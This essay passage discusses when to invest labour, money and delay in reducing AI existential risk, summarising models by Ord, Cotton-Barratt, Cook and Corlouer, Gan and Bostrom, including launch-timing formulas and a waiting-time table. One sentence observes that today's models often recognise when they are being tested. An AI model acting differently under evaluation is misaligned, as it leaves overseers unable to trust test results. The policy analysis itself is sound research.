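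Even if we know the odds of finishing, we still have to decide which work to do first. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord explained when an hour of work is more valuable early and when it is more valuable late. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. People can't see distant dangers clearly, so they may spend years on the wrong danger, or on a solution that somebody would have found anyway. He thought specific research done decades ahead could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

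Other kinds of work are worth more early. It is better to correct a mistaken strategy before people have put years into it, and a skill is more useful to someone who has longer to use it. Recruiting people who will recruit others can multiply the effort available later. Some research also has to start early because its steps must be done in order, although Ord was least sure how early. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on strategy, skills and growth, and leave most of the specific research until later.

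That advice assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. At a growth rate of 20% a year, one hour becomes about 95 after 25 years but only six after ten. With a decade left, recruiting is still useful, but researchers can no longer put off specific research. They can also see the problem more clearly because they can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. One reader of the essay had argued for doing some research early in any case, because it teaches people things that planning can't and attracts others who want to do research.

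Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, reached a conclusion more favourable to early work in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). His argument rests on diminishing returns and on the expectation that more people will join the field. If AI arrives late, many people will have worked on safety by then, and one more will add little. If it arrives early, only the few who started in time can help. With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the total effort brings the same benefit, the value of an extra unit of work aimed at a particular arrival date is proportional to

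*p* ÷ *W*

where *p* is the probability of that date and *W* is the total work that people will have done by then. Take an early date with a 10% chance and three units of work behind it, and a late one with a 50% chance and 30 units. The early date is five times less likely, but an extra unit of work aimed at it is worth twice as much. This gives hedging a firmer basis than caution alone.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer applied similar reasoning to money in 2022. In their model, funders who wait earn interest, while funders who spend build up research and influence, which take time to accumulate and can go out of date. The funders choose a spending schedule that maximises the sum, over all possible arrival dates, of

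*p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the chance that AI arrives at time *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well given what the money has achieved by then. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when they were spending at most 3%. Forecasts have shortened since, which would usually raise the best rate, because money that is still in the bank when AI arrives has achieved nothing.

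### How long safety research needs to meet a limit on risk

In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, at a rate that rises with the share of chips devoted to it. The danger in any month is

*λ* = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having AI at its current level for a month, *v* is how fast capabilities grow, and *k* is the danger of each step up in capability. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Slower progress exposes people to each level for longer, but it also gives knowledge more time to grow.

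Because *S* reduces all later danger, Gan favours doing much of the safety work early. At the model's ordinary rate of work, safety research halves the danger about every eight months. Gan got the eight-month figure by fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's guesses about risk, so it is an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan's advice to start early is compatible with Ord's advice to wait, because Ord was writing about work done decades ahead, when people could easily choose the wrong problem, while the company in Gan's model already has the systems it needs to study.

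A companion paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), asks how long development must take if the danger may never exceed a fixed ceiling. The least possible time is

*T* = ln(*h* ÷ *c*) ÷ *r*

where *h* is now the danger of the final system without any safety research, *c* is the ceiling, and *r* is the fastest rate at which safety knowledge can grow. If a government insists on a deadline shorter than *T*, no way of dividing up the chips will meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

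This comes close to a formula for whether ten years is enough. If the danger has to fall to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, researchers must halve it between six and seven times. That would take at least 6.6 years at one halving a year, so a decade might be enough, but more than 13 years at one halving every two years. Ten years is too short if each halving takes longer than about 18 months. The formula gives only a minimum, though, and nobody knows the true rate. It also assumes that progress is steady, whereas MIRI expects alignment to depend on a theory that researchers either have or lack.

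### The cost of preparing too early

Preparation has drawbacks, so people can't simply plan for the earliest possible date. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules are easier for large companies to follow than for their smaller rivals, and that restrictions on open models could leave powerful AI in a few hands. Rules might also prevent people from using AI for defence, for example to find weaknesses in software. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and hard to measure, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the threat of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any safety measure, since a large enough potential loss will always outweigh the measure's drawbacks.

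Acting too early can also reduce public support for acting later. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI development could backfire. If governments pause before there is much to learn from the delay, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A pause that exempts national security could move the most advanced work into the military.

These costs differ widely between preparations. A government that trains safety evaluators ten years too soon wastes some salaries and probably learns something useful from their work, whereas one that halts an industry ten years too soon loses far more and may be unable to halt it again later. It makes sense to start cheap, reversible measures on weak evidence and to require better evidence for expensive or irreversible ones. Because expensive measures also tend to take the longest to prepare, governments can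 begin the inexpensive groundwork now, such as drafting treaties and testing inspection equipment, in case they need it.

### The cost of waiting for safer AI

A decade of preparation has a further cost if superintelligence would bring large benefits, because people go without them in the meantime. The cost that Bostrom stresses is deaths, of which there are about 170,000 every day, or some 62 million a year. His simplest calculation compares launching it immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

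(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice between now and never is artificial, since people could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

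*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *δ*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate today (one in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (one in 1,400) and *δ* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the launch should come when the risk reaches about 19%. At that point, another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die waiting who could otherwise have benefited. The table gives some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculates, counted from the moment when a launch is possible.

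| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk at the start: 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A wait of about ten years is best when the risk starts at around 50% and safety work is fairly slow. A long wait is unnecessary if the work is faster, and pointless if it is very slow, unless the risk is extremely high. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, if people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years.

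Bostrom's more detailed model also affects how to use the decade before AI arrives. He expects safety work to go fastest just after very capable AI exists, when researchers can study the actual system. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best policy is therefore to pause at that point for some months or a few years, and a year of delay then is worth more than a year of delay now. In a version where researchers can also test the system, the best policy is to launch soon if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. That works only if the tests are informative, and today's models often recognise when they are being tested.

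How much risk is worth accepting also depends on who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the dangers of waiting against the danger of launching, and finds that a risk of a few percent could be reasonable for humanity as a whole. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk. Better safety techniques could therefore fail to make the world safer if the people who control AI respond by launching sooner.

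In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speed abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, and by Bostrom's reasoning older people have more to gain from an early launch, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Anyone who thinks the present risk is that high can reach a similar conclusion from Bostrom's model without giving any weight to future generations. In that model, if the risk starts at 95% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait is 15 and a half years.
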